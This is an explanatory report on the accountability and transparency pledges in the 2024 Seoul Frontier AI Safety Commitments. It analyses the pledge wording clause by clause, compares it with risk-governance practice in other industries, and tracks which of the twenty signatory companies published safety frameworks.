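# Accountability and Transparency Pledges in the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

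## What the companies signed in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by companies about how they develop advanced artificial intelligence. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more had joined by February 2025. People who follow AI policy usually call them the Seoul commitments.

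Each signatory promised to test its most capable models for severe risks, decide in advance how much risk is too much, and hold back any model it cannot make safe enough. It also promised to make specific people inside the company responsible for this work and to keep the public informed about its progress. These accountability and transparency pledges come at the end of the document, but they are important because without them outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping its other promises. The commitments are not legally binding, and the signatories themselves called them "voluntary".

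### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The Seoul meeting was the second in a series that began with the AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. In it, they encouraged AI developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" on their plans for handling harmful capabilities. They did not ask for a particular document or set a deadline, but they planned to meet again in 2024.

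The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from one session at Bletchley, lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI as attending. All of them signed in Seoul, with Google and Google DeepMind as a single entry, along with seven companies from outside that session.

Only companies make promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but governments signed separate documents in Seoul. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the Ministerial Statement, the governments agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. China sent representatives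 to Seoul but signed neither document.

### The text

The quotations below come from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial plain-text copy that AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, collected in September 2024. It matches the phrases that the UK government quoted on the day. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows one later update, on 7 February 2025, and the note beside it mentions only additional organisations.

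The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do. The definition sets no threshold for computing power, cost or test scores, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. It also leaves each company to decide which of its models qualify. On a literal reading, a company that trails the leaders could argue that it has no frontier models and therefore nothing to assess.

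The definition is also narrower than the one governments used at Bletchley, which included specialised systems if their capabilities were dangerous enough. The Seoul commitments would not cover a model built only to design proteins, however much harm it could do.

The eight numbered paragraphs sit under three "outcomes".

| Outcome | Paragraph | What each company promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies identify, assess and manage risks | I | Assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
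| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and watch how close its models come |
| | III | Explain how it will find and apply safeguards, including security for the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of unreleased models |
| | IV | Lay down in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy that model |
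| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this, and take account of new science and standards |
| 2. Companies are accountable | VI (accountability pledge) | Adhere to I–V, including through internal accountability and governance frameworks with roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources |
| 3. Companies are appropriately transparent to outsiders | VII (transparency pledge) | Be publicly transparent about how it implements I–VI, with exceptions for added risk and sensitive commercial information, and share more with trusted actors such as its home government |
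| | VIII (outside-involvement pledge) | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, the adequacy of its safety framework and its adherence to that framework |

The accountability pledge covers paragraphs I to V, and the transparency pledge covers those paragraphs and the accountability pledge itself. Each company therefore pledged to report publicly on its internal governance as well as its tests and safeguards, subject to the exceptions. The pledge on outside involvement is weaker, since a company could satisfy it by explaining that it involves no outsiders.

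The preamble to the eight numbered paragraphs contains two important promises. In one, the signatories commit to develop their models responsibly, in line with those paragraphs, and to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" showing how they have done so. The deadline was "the upcoming AI Summit in France". That meeting, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025), so the first sixteen companies had a little under nine months.

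The deadline for publishing a safety framework is the only one in the document. The framework is supposed to show how a company meets all the commitments, so one that covers testing but leaves out governance is incomplete even if it is published on time. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

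The signatories also wrote that, because the science is still developing, their approaches to meeting the three outcomes may change, and that in that case they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". The wording does not stop a company from loosening its framework, but the company has to tell the public why. Outsiders can check this fairly easily by comparing two versions of a framework and looking for the explanation.

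The preamble also lists "current best practices" that the signatories affirm. These include internal and external red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model do harm, to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and giving users ways to recognise AI-generated audio and images. The companies also commit to reporting publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses, which directly concerns transparency. In practice they do this mostly in the system card or model card released with a new model.

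### Safety frameworks and thresholds

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, the year before the Seoul summit, and the first company published one that September. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a scholarly account of British AI regulation, the Seoul commitments were inspired by the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Signing mostly committed those three companies to continuing an existing practice, while most of the other signatories had to write a new kind of document.

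Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe these frameworks as policies on how companies "identify, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI". Drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, they expect a framework to cover four things: how the company finds risks; how it measures them and how much risk it will tolerate; what it will do to reduce them; and who inside the company decides and who checks the decision. Companies give these frameworks different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

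A framework depends on its thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a company says it must add safeguards or stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the resulting rules "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model reaches a certain level, the company must respond in a certain way.

OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons, from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, is a simple example. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a "novice", someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical agent, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could offer. OpenAI then cannot release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI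 then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

An outsider could check the "if" half of the rule more easily than the "then" half. The "if" half describes a person, a task and a point of comparison, so a laboratory could design an experiment around it. The "then" half depends on the word "sufficiently", and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should pair each danger threshold with a measurable threshold for the safeguards, and should base both on a stated maximum of acceptable risk. The Seoul text requires less. It says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but has no matching requirement for the safeguards.

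The text also uses "threshold" loosely. Companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. Under paragraph IV, they may continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. This condition fits a threshold defined by risk, because safeguards can lower risk, but it fits one defined by capability less well, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen still has that ability after the company adds a filter. Companies with capability thresholds, OpenAI among them, therefore add safeguards when a model reaches one, and stop only if the safeguards fall short.

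At the close of the summit, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, described the pledge in stronger terms than the companies had agreed to. In the UK government's press release of 22 May 2024, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, she spoke of "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". The companies' pledge allows them to release a model that has crossed a capability threshold if they themselves judge the safeguards adequate.

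The companies did not define "severe risks". The governments gave two examples in their Ministerial Statement: AI that helps non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight. According to METR's comparison, the published frameworks most often address biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but without a definition, companies could interpret the term differently. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, and METR notes that it emphasizes risks in particular fields of use over catastrophic risks.

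### Who signed, and who did not

*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, lists the sixteen original companies. The four later companies appeared in the update of 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the additions the same day.

| Home | Signed by 21 May 2024 | Listed on 7 February 2025 |
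|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |

The four additional companies were listed on 7 February, but neither the UK government nor MLex gave the date each one agreed, and the UK technology ministry did not answer MLex's questions. Any company that joined that week had only days before the deadline for publishing a framework.

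The twenty signatories are a mixed group. Eleven are American, including most of the companies people associate with frontier AI. Samsung makes phones and chips, and Nvidia mainly designs the chips that other companies use to train their models. The Technology Innovation Institute is an Abu Dhabi research body that releases its language models openly. Magic, in California, works on automating research and programming. MiniMax makes multimodal models and chatbots that play characters. The same eight paragraphs apply to all of them, although a phone maker has to manage very different dangers from OpenAI.

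The more serious gap in 2024 was the near absence of Chinese companies. Singer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, ranked third in market share among China's providers of language models to businesses. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, which Singer counted among the developers of strong models, did not sign. He did not attribute their absence to indifference. The people behind the commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* lists Alibaba and Baidu among the pledge's first signatories.

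Singer found that the two documents use similar language, particularly on red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and setting up safety organisations within companies. The Seoul commitments focus on thresholds that a company should not cross and the steps it takes on reaching them, while the Chinese pledge covers data security, infrastructure and open-source releases more fully. The Chinese pledge therefore commits its signatories to some transparency, but it does not include the Seoul promise to hold back a model in the extreme case.

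Singer hoped in January 2025 that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the summit, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. In December 2025, METR still counted only four additions to the original sixteen signatories.

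## What the accountability pledge asks for, clause by clause

The accountability pledge is one sentence of 28 words. Together with the pledges on transparency and outside involvement, it comes to about 130 words, which are nearly everything the Seoul commitments contain on who inside a company is responsible for safety and how outsiders learn what happened. The signatories attached no guidance or examples, so anyone checking whether a company has kept these promises has to work out from the wording what each clause would look like in practice.

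### Eight duties in three paragraphs

Paragraph VI contains five duties, paragraph VII two and paragraph VIII one. The words "including by" in paragraph VI make governance one means of adhering to paragraphs I to V, so a company that releases a model it had judged too dangerous breaks the pledge, however good its committees are. A company would also fall short if it handled every model well but put nobody in charge, because the sentence expressly mentions frameworks and roles.

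Paragraph VIII refers to the "safety framework (as described under I-VI)", and paragraph VI covers governance, so a signatory cannot fairly treat its governance arrangements as a private matter separate from the framework it publishes.

None of the eight duties comes with a test. The tests in this table are inferences from the wording.

| Duty | Evidence that the company kept it | Evidence of a breach | Could an outsider see either? |
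|---|---|---|---|
| Adhere to I–V (VI) | Dated risk assessments, written thresholds, and records of what the company did when a model came near one | The company releases a model without assessing it, or with safeguards it had itself judged too weak | Partly. Missing thresholds are visible; a skipped internal test usually is not |
| Develop a governance framework (VI) | A document on who decides, who checks and how disagreements end | No such document, or one that staff ignore | The document, if published. Rarely whether staff follow it |
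| Keep reviewing it (VI) | Dated versions with reasons for changes, and minutes of reviews that changed nothing | The framework stays the same after an incident exposes a gap in it | Partly. Versions are visible, reviews are not |
| Assign roles and responsibilities (VI) | A named post or committee for each risk and each decision | Nobody had authority over a decision, or several people each thought another had taken it | The assignment, if published. Confusion only through a leak or an inquiry |
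| Provide sufficient resources (VI) | Staff, computing power and time that match the tests the company planned | A team drops or shortens tests because it runs out of people or time | Rarely |
| Report publicly on implementation (VII) | Regular reports on what the company did under I–VI, with any omissions marked and explained | Silence on a paragraph, with no reason given | Silence, yes. Whether a stated reason is genuine, no |
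| Share more with trusted actors (VII) | The home government confirms that it received the material | The government asks and receives nothing | Only if one side discloses it |
| Explain outside involvement (VIII) | A statement covering risks, the framework's adequacy and adherence to it, even if the answer is "nobody" | No statement, or one that covers only part of this | Yes |

Outsiders can see much of what a company writes but little of what it does. Only the last row has a plain "yes", and that duty demands the least of the company. Stelling and colleagues met the same limit when they assessed published frameworks. A company with careful internal practice and a thin document can score below one with a detailed document and poor follow-through. They conclude that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent auditing.

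### The words that leave room

The pledge loosely defines "sufficient" resources as enough "to do so", meaning enough to adhere to paragraphs I to V. If a company's safety team is too small to carry out the assessments that paragraph I requires, its resources are insufficient even if the company says otherwise. But only someone who knows which tests the team dropped can make that argument. Each signatory sets its own safety budget and judges whether it is sufficient. In aviation, by contrast, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes, the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, so aircraft makers don't choose their own meaning of "safe enough".

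The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs. It qualifies risk assessment before and during training, the use of evaluation results, home governments' input on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details. Paragraph VII also uses a weaker verb for private sharing than for public disclosure. Companies "will" provide public transparency, but they "should" share more with trusted actors. A company can therefore share nothing with its government on the grounds that it did not consider sharing appropriate.

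The text defines a company's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Eleven of the twenty signatories are headquartered in the United States and none in the UK, so the UK government can receive confidential material under this clause only if a company counts it as a trusted actor.

Because paragraph VIII includes the phrase "if at all", the companies promised only to explain whether they involve outsiders in assessing risks, safety plans and follow-through. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, a commentary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, takes the third outcome to mean that companies should involve outsiders. The promise still requires something of companies, because it covers three separate matters. A company that reports hiring outside testers to probe a model has covered the model's risks, but it also has to disclose whether anyone outside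 judges the framework itself and whether anyone outside checks that the company follows it.

As written, the exception for commercial information is stricter than its reputation suggests, because a company may withhold sensitive information only if the harm from disclosing it would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The wording leaves unclear whether the same test applies to disclosures that would increase risk, so a company could argue that any increase, however small, justifies withholding information. In either case the company makes this judgment itself, in private, and the text does not require it to say that it has withheld something.

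These exceptions fit some parts of the commitments much better than others. A detailed account of how a model failed a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and a description of a training method could help a competitor. But the exceptions give a company little reason to withhold most of the information covered by paragraph VI. It is much harder to see how an attacker or competitor would gain from learning which executive can stop a release, or how many times the board discussed safety last year. Budgets and staff numbers are a closer case, because rivals might infer a company's plans from them.

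Companies and their critics may also disagree about what "implementation" means. A company could claim that the published framework promised in the preamble is all the transparency it owes, but paragraph VII would then add almost nothing. A framework written before a model exists describes what the company intends to do, and implementation is what it then does. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores sixteen companies on pledges from 2023, recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form others can verify. Read as a duty to report conduct, paragraph VII covers the disclosure but does not require that anyone be able to verify it.

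### How other industries divide the work

The signatories did not define "accountability", so its meaning has to come from an outside standard. Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, take their standard from high-risk industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. They summarize risk governance as "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done".

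The work starts with a risk owner, a senior manager responsible for one particular risk. Without one, each person in a group can assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. The next step is escalation, an agreed way to report a changed risk to someone with the power to act. Campos and colleagues stress escalation for AI because the level of risk can change quickly, and a warning held until the next quarterly meeting may come after the release.

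A challenge function questions the owners' decisions. In many companies this is a chief risk officer with a central team, who runs the risk management process but makes no risk decisions. Campos and colleagues insist on this separation because unchallenged senior managers tend to put deadlines and performance targets ahead of safety. The board of directors sits above both and oversees senior management with a longer-term view, usually through an audit or risk committee. The United States has required listed companies to have audit committees since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

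Auditors then check whether the arrangements work. Internal auditors are employees who may examine any process in the company. They report to the board's audit committee, so the managers under examination do not control the findings. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that such a team would give the board a more accurate picture of risk and could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can gain control of it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it. External auditors are independent of the company and often have technical knowledge that its staff lack. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, risk management can become "purely performative".

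The last element is a culture in which staff speak up. Engineers several levels below the executives often notice a problem first, and each layer of management has reasons to pass on good news and soften bad news. Aviation addresses this with a "just culture", in which people can report errors without fear of retaliation. The Seoul text contains no such promise to employees.

The signatories also did not promise to adopt the rest of the list, so not having an audit team is not in itself a breach. Stelling and colleagues, who based their scoring on the same framework, call it an aspirational benchmark. The framework still helps in interpreting paragraph VI. "Roles" and "responsibilities" plainly cover risk owners, and "internal accountability" can reasonably cover challenge, board oversight and internal audit. External audit is covered only indirectly, since a company might have to mention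 it under paragraph VIII.

Paragraph VI covers only internal accountability, although its drafters had more specific language available. Seven months before the Seoul summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed practices that companies might adopt, including internal accountability "alongside external verification", and gave internal risk governance, record-keeping and independent audits as examples. METR's comparison of company policies also uses "accountability" for both internal and external oversight.

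### A one-sentence framework

Suppose an invented signatory publishes a safety framework of one true sentence: "Senior leaders review safety before release." The company has published nothing else on the subject.

The company is publicly failing to adhere to paragraphs I to V. A review before release might count as a risk assessment under paragraph I, but paragraphs II and IV require companies to set out thresholds and the steps they will take on reaching them, and the company has set out neither.

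The company arguably meets two of the governance duties. It has a framework of a sort, since the sentence identifies who decides and when, and the Seoul text sets no minimum length or content. It has also assigned a role by making "senior leaders" responsible for reviewing safety. The sentence names no individual, but paragraph VI does not require that.

The sentence doesn't show whether the company has kept its duties on continuous review, resources and the sharing of confidential material. The company's leaders may revisit their process every month, fund a large testing team and brief their government in detail, or they may do none of these things. An outsider has no grounds for saying the company broke any of these duties, and the company can claim to have kept them all.

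The company narrowly fails to meet the clause on public reporting. The sentence describes a practice, which gives some information about implementation. But after the company has released a few models, readers still do not know whether the reviews took place, what they found or whether they delayed anything. The company has not invoked an exception to explain the missing information.

A company that has explained nothing about outside involvement clearly fails that part of the pledge. It could fix this by adding the sentence "No outsiders take part", and would then comply more fully without having changed its safety practice.

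An example makes the weakness of the original sentence clearer. Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Friday, and on Wednesday a test suggests that the model gives substantial help to people planning cyberattacks. On Thursday the senior leaders, whose bonuses depend on the launch, discuss the result for twenty minutes and decide to go ahead. They have done exactly what the company said they would do, even though the engineer who ran the test has no way to raise it with the board, nobody without a stake in the launch has questioned the decision, and no auditor will later ask to see the notes.

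A company could write a better version with only a few more sentences. For example, it could state that the head of security owns the risk of cyberattacks, that a risk officer with no launch targets gives a written opinion before each release, and that a board committee decides if the two disagree. It could add that internal auditors examine two releases a year and that the company publishes whether it followed its own process. Each of these statements is informative because it could turn out to be false, and none discloses a trade secret.

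### Why the wording is loose, and what that costs

One good reason not to write all of this into an international pledge is that the science is young. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. The UK government warned in its 2023 list that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable, and it left companies to judge which ones suited them. A detailed rule agreed in May 2024 could have locked in a bad method, or encouraged companies to keep following a procedure after it had stopped being useful.

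The companies also differ too much to share one governance structure. Listed companies such as Microsoft and Amazon already have audit committees, which could extend their work to AI risk fairly easily, while a start-up may have no auditors. Loose wording probably helped to attract a long list of signatories, including fierce American rivals and a Chinese company, because companies would have been less willing to sign a text that demanded external audits. When asked on the day whether voluntary pledges were enough, the UK technology ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and called them "a historic first", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

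A pledge nobody can fail gives no assurance, because a careless company could claim to have assigned roles and sufficient resources as truthfully as a careful one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several approaches to governing AI, rates accountability under voluntary commitments by leading AI companies as "failing", because companies report on themselves and nobody outside verifies the reports. That rating covers the White House pledges and three companies' own policies as well as Seoul, so it applies to the whole approach rather than to paragraph VI in particular.

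The argument that the science is immature is also weaker for governance than for testing. Researchers are still working out how to measure dangerous capabilities, but banks and airlines decided long ago that the person who wants to launch should not be the only one who judges the risk. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that new AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management or may undermine it. The newness of the field is a poor reason for leaving out an established practice that would work.

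Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible frameworks can help companies learn, and that outside auditors could hold companies accountable by verifying what they do, even where public promises are loosely worded. Loose wording or the lack of an outside check might be tolerable alone, but paragraphs VI to VIII permit both.

The drafters could have avoided this without imposing one structure on every company. They already asked for thresholds that someone could check, and the UK government's 2023 list had gone further, proposing ones specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The same standard would work for governance. Each company would design its own process and describe it precisely enough that two people reading the same records would agree on whether the company had followed it.

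## Which signatories published a safety framework

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check, because it had a deadline and should have produced a document. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework and six had not. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had each published something that probably doesn't count as one.

### METR's list

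The most useful record is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that links to each company's document. In March 2025, a month after the Paris deadline, METR listed eleven companies as having published a safety framework, although xAI's was still a draft. It named seven that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks. Samsung had written a framework for on-device AI, which runs on phones and other devices instead of in data centres.

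In a longer report from the same month, METR counted twelve frameworks because it included a risk assessment by Nvidia. By December 2025, METR had also moved Nvidia to the list of companies with published frameworks on its web page, and xAI's framework was no longer a draft. Stelling and colleagues also assessed twelve frameworks.

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. Comparing the twelve with the original sixteen therefore overstates how many kept the promise.

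In the table below, "by" gives the month in which a source recorded the document, which may be older.

| Signatory | First framework | Latest version on record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Version 3.1, by June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta), before the Seoul summit | Version 2, by December 2025 |
| Google | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, before the Seoul summit | Version 3.0, by December 2025 |
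| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Original still listed in December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft), February 2025 | Final version, by December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, February 2025 | Original still listed in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, by March 2025 | Original still listed in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, by March 2025 | Original still listed in December 2025 |
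| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, by March 2025 | Original still listed in December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework, by March 2025 | Original still listed in December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy, by March 2025 | Original still listed in December 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, by March 2025 | Original still listed in December 2025 |
| IBM | None; a summary of existing practices, by March 2025 | None |
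| Samsung Electronics | None for severe risks; an on-device framework, by March 2025 | None |
| 01.AI | None | None |
| Inflection AI | None | None |
| MiniMax | None | None |
| Mistral AI | None | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | None |
| Zhipu.ai | None | None |

Some of the right-hand column is probably out of date. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. All five were already on METR's list. The institute also graded Mistral AI but did not name it among the companies with new frameworks, which suggests that Mistral still had none by July 2026. For the other five companies without a framework, the best evidence is still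 METR's list from December 2025.

The deadline seems to have had an effect. In August 2024 METR compared three frameworks, all from companies that had them before Seoul, and by the following March it had nine more to compare. Nine of the eleven American signatories have published a framework, but only three of the nine from elsewhere have (Cohere, Naver and G42). None of the three Chinese signatories has. Two of the companies without one, Inflection AI and Mistral AI, had attended the Bletchley session on safety testing, so the idea was not new to them. MiniMax and 01.AI joined around the time of the deadline, which helps explain why they missed it but is a weaker reason for still having no framework at the end of 2025.

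### What counts as a framework

IBM and Samsung each published a document with "framework" in its title. A footnote in METR's longer report of March 2025 mentions both as "similar documents" published in response to the Seoul commitments, but METR leaves them out of its count. The Seoul text supports that decision because it asks for a framework "focused on severe risks", and neither IBM's general account of corporate governance nor Samsung's policy for AI on phones clearly has that focus.

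Samsung could reply that it has no frontier models, and some of the six companies with no framework could say the same. A one-sentence public statement to that effect would let outsiders distinguish a company that thinks the promise doesn't apply to it from one that has ignored it.

Some of the twelve would also have difficulty meeting a strict reading. Cohere's framework concentrates on risks to its business customers, and METR finds a similar emphasis on particular fields of use in Nvidia's. In its December 2025 edition, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but none in those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. This isn't automatically a breach, because paragraph II lets companies define thresholds in other ways, but those three are further from what most people would expect after reading the Seoul announcement.

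The promise in paragraph IV to hold back a model in the extreme case is a stricter test. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere had neither. Depending on how strict the criteria are, fourteen, twelve, nine or six signatories have a framework.

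### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, reached a harsher verdict than METR in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, a report card published in February 2025. The group checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment by 10 February, and gave each company a letter grade for the quality of its policy.

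Ten of the sixteen companies had failed at least one component, among them Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Six received an F, and Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-. The Midas Project found all the companies' risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, though it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, breaks this result down further. Six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

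This fits METR's list better than it first appears. In March 2025, METR's list included ten of the original sixteen signatories. The other six are probably the ones the Midas Project judged to have fallen short. The four partial cases would then be companies that had published something incomplete. These must include Meta and xAI, which METR counted as having published and the Midas Project counted as failing.

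The grades deserve less weight than the count. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, introduced the tracker in *tylerjohnston's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, on the first day of the Paris summit. He told readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them one opinionated view of the policies as written and, where he had evidence, as carried out. A reader who cares more about security than about thresholds could reasonably rank the companies differently.

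Johnston gave the tracker its own website and planned to update it as companies released or changed their policies. Others, including the ITU, still quote the February 2025 results. Those results predate OpenAI's Version 2 and xAI's final framework, so they are good evidence of who met the deadline but not of where companies stand now.

### Drafts and revisions

xAI shows how much a single entry on a list can hide. It released a draft framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May to publish a final one. It missed that deadline too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported after the Midas Project pointed it out. The final version was therefore at least three months late by the Seoul timetable.

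xAI's final framework was not much firmer than its draft. In the draft, xAI outlined thresholds, metrics and procedures that "could be used" to manage safety, and in the final version it outlined ones that it "may utilize". METR did find additions in the final version, including conditions for halting deployment.

Revisions can also weaken a framework. Anthropic's policy is the oldest. Its version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, according to the company's page, and METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.1 in June 2026. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. A few months earlier, METR had found conditions for halting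 both development and deployment at six companies, including these four. All four remain signatories with a published framework.

The Seoul text allows such changes if the company explains them publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened a commitment without clearly justifying the change. They argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has sensibly adapted a commitment or backed away from it.

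### Whether anyone is accountable

The accountability pledge is about whether a framework puts a named person or body in charge, which a list of publications does not show. METR's comparison also records whether each framework has an accountability element. In March 2025, METR found that ten of the twelve frameworks had this element, all except xAI's and Nvidia's. In December, it found that all twelve did.

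The apparent progress may be real in xAI's case, since xAI had replaced its draft. METR's list shows no revision of Nvidia's document, so METR probably read the same text more generously the second time. METR also defines the element as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight, so a company can be credited with it without having set up any. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found that even the leading companies' fuller frameworks sometimes lacked clear decision authority.

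Some of the published promises are also conditional. Meta promised to secure its most dangerous models only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google's reasoning has some merit, because one careful company cannot prevent a harm that its rivals' models make possible. But the promises the companies made in Seoul did not depend on what competitors did. A framework with this condition meets the commitment to publish but leaves open whether Google will follow it.

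A published framework is weak evidence of what happens inside a company, and the lack of one doesn't prove that a company has no safety rules. Mistral AI, for example, may have careful internal rules that it has never published. It would still have broken its promise to publish, and outsiders would have no way of knowing about the rules.

### A framework that only a regulator sees

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that the code requires them to give a safety framework to the EU AI Office, the body that oversees these rules. A company could therefore have a framework that European officials have read but the public has not. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish theirs. Mistral AI is the only Seoul signatory headquartered in the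 EU, but companies based elsewhere can also sign the code.

Sending the framework only to the AI Office would not satisfy the Seoul text, because the signatories promised to demonstrate what they had done "by publishing a safety framework". The UK government understood the promise the same way, announcing on the day it was made that the companies had committed to "public transparency on their approaches to frontier AI safety".

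A company that has not published a framework could best defend itself by citing the exceptions in paragraph VII, since the framework is the main account of how it implements the other paragraphs. But those exceptions are hard to apply to a whole document, and twelve competitors have already published their frameworks without claiming that doing so harmed them disproportionately.

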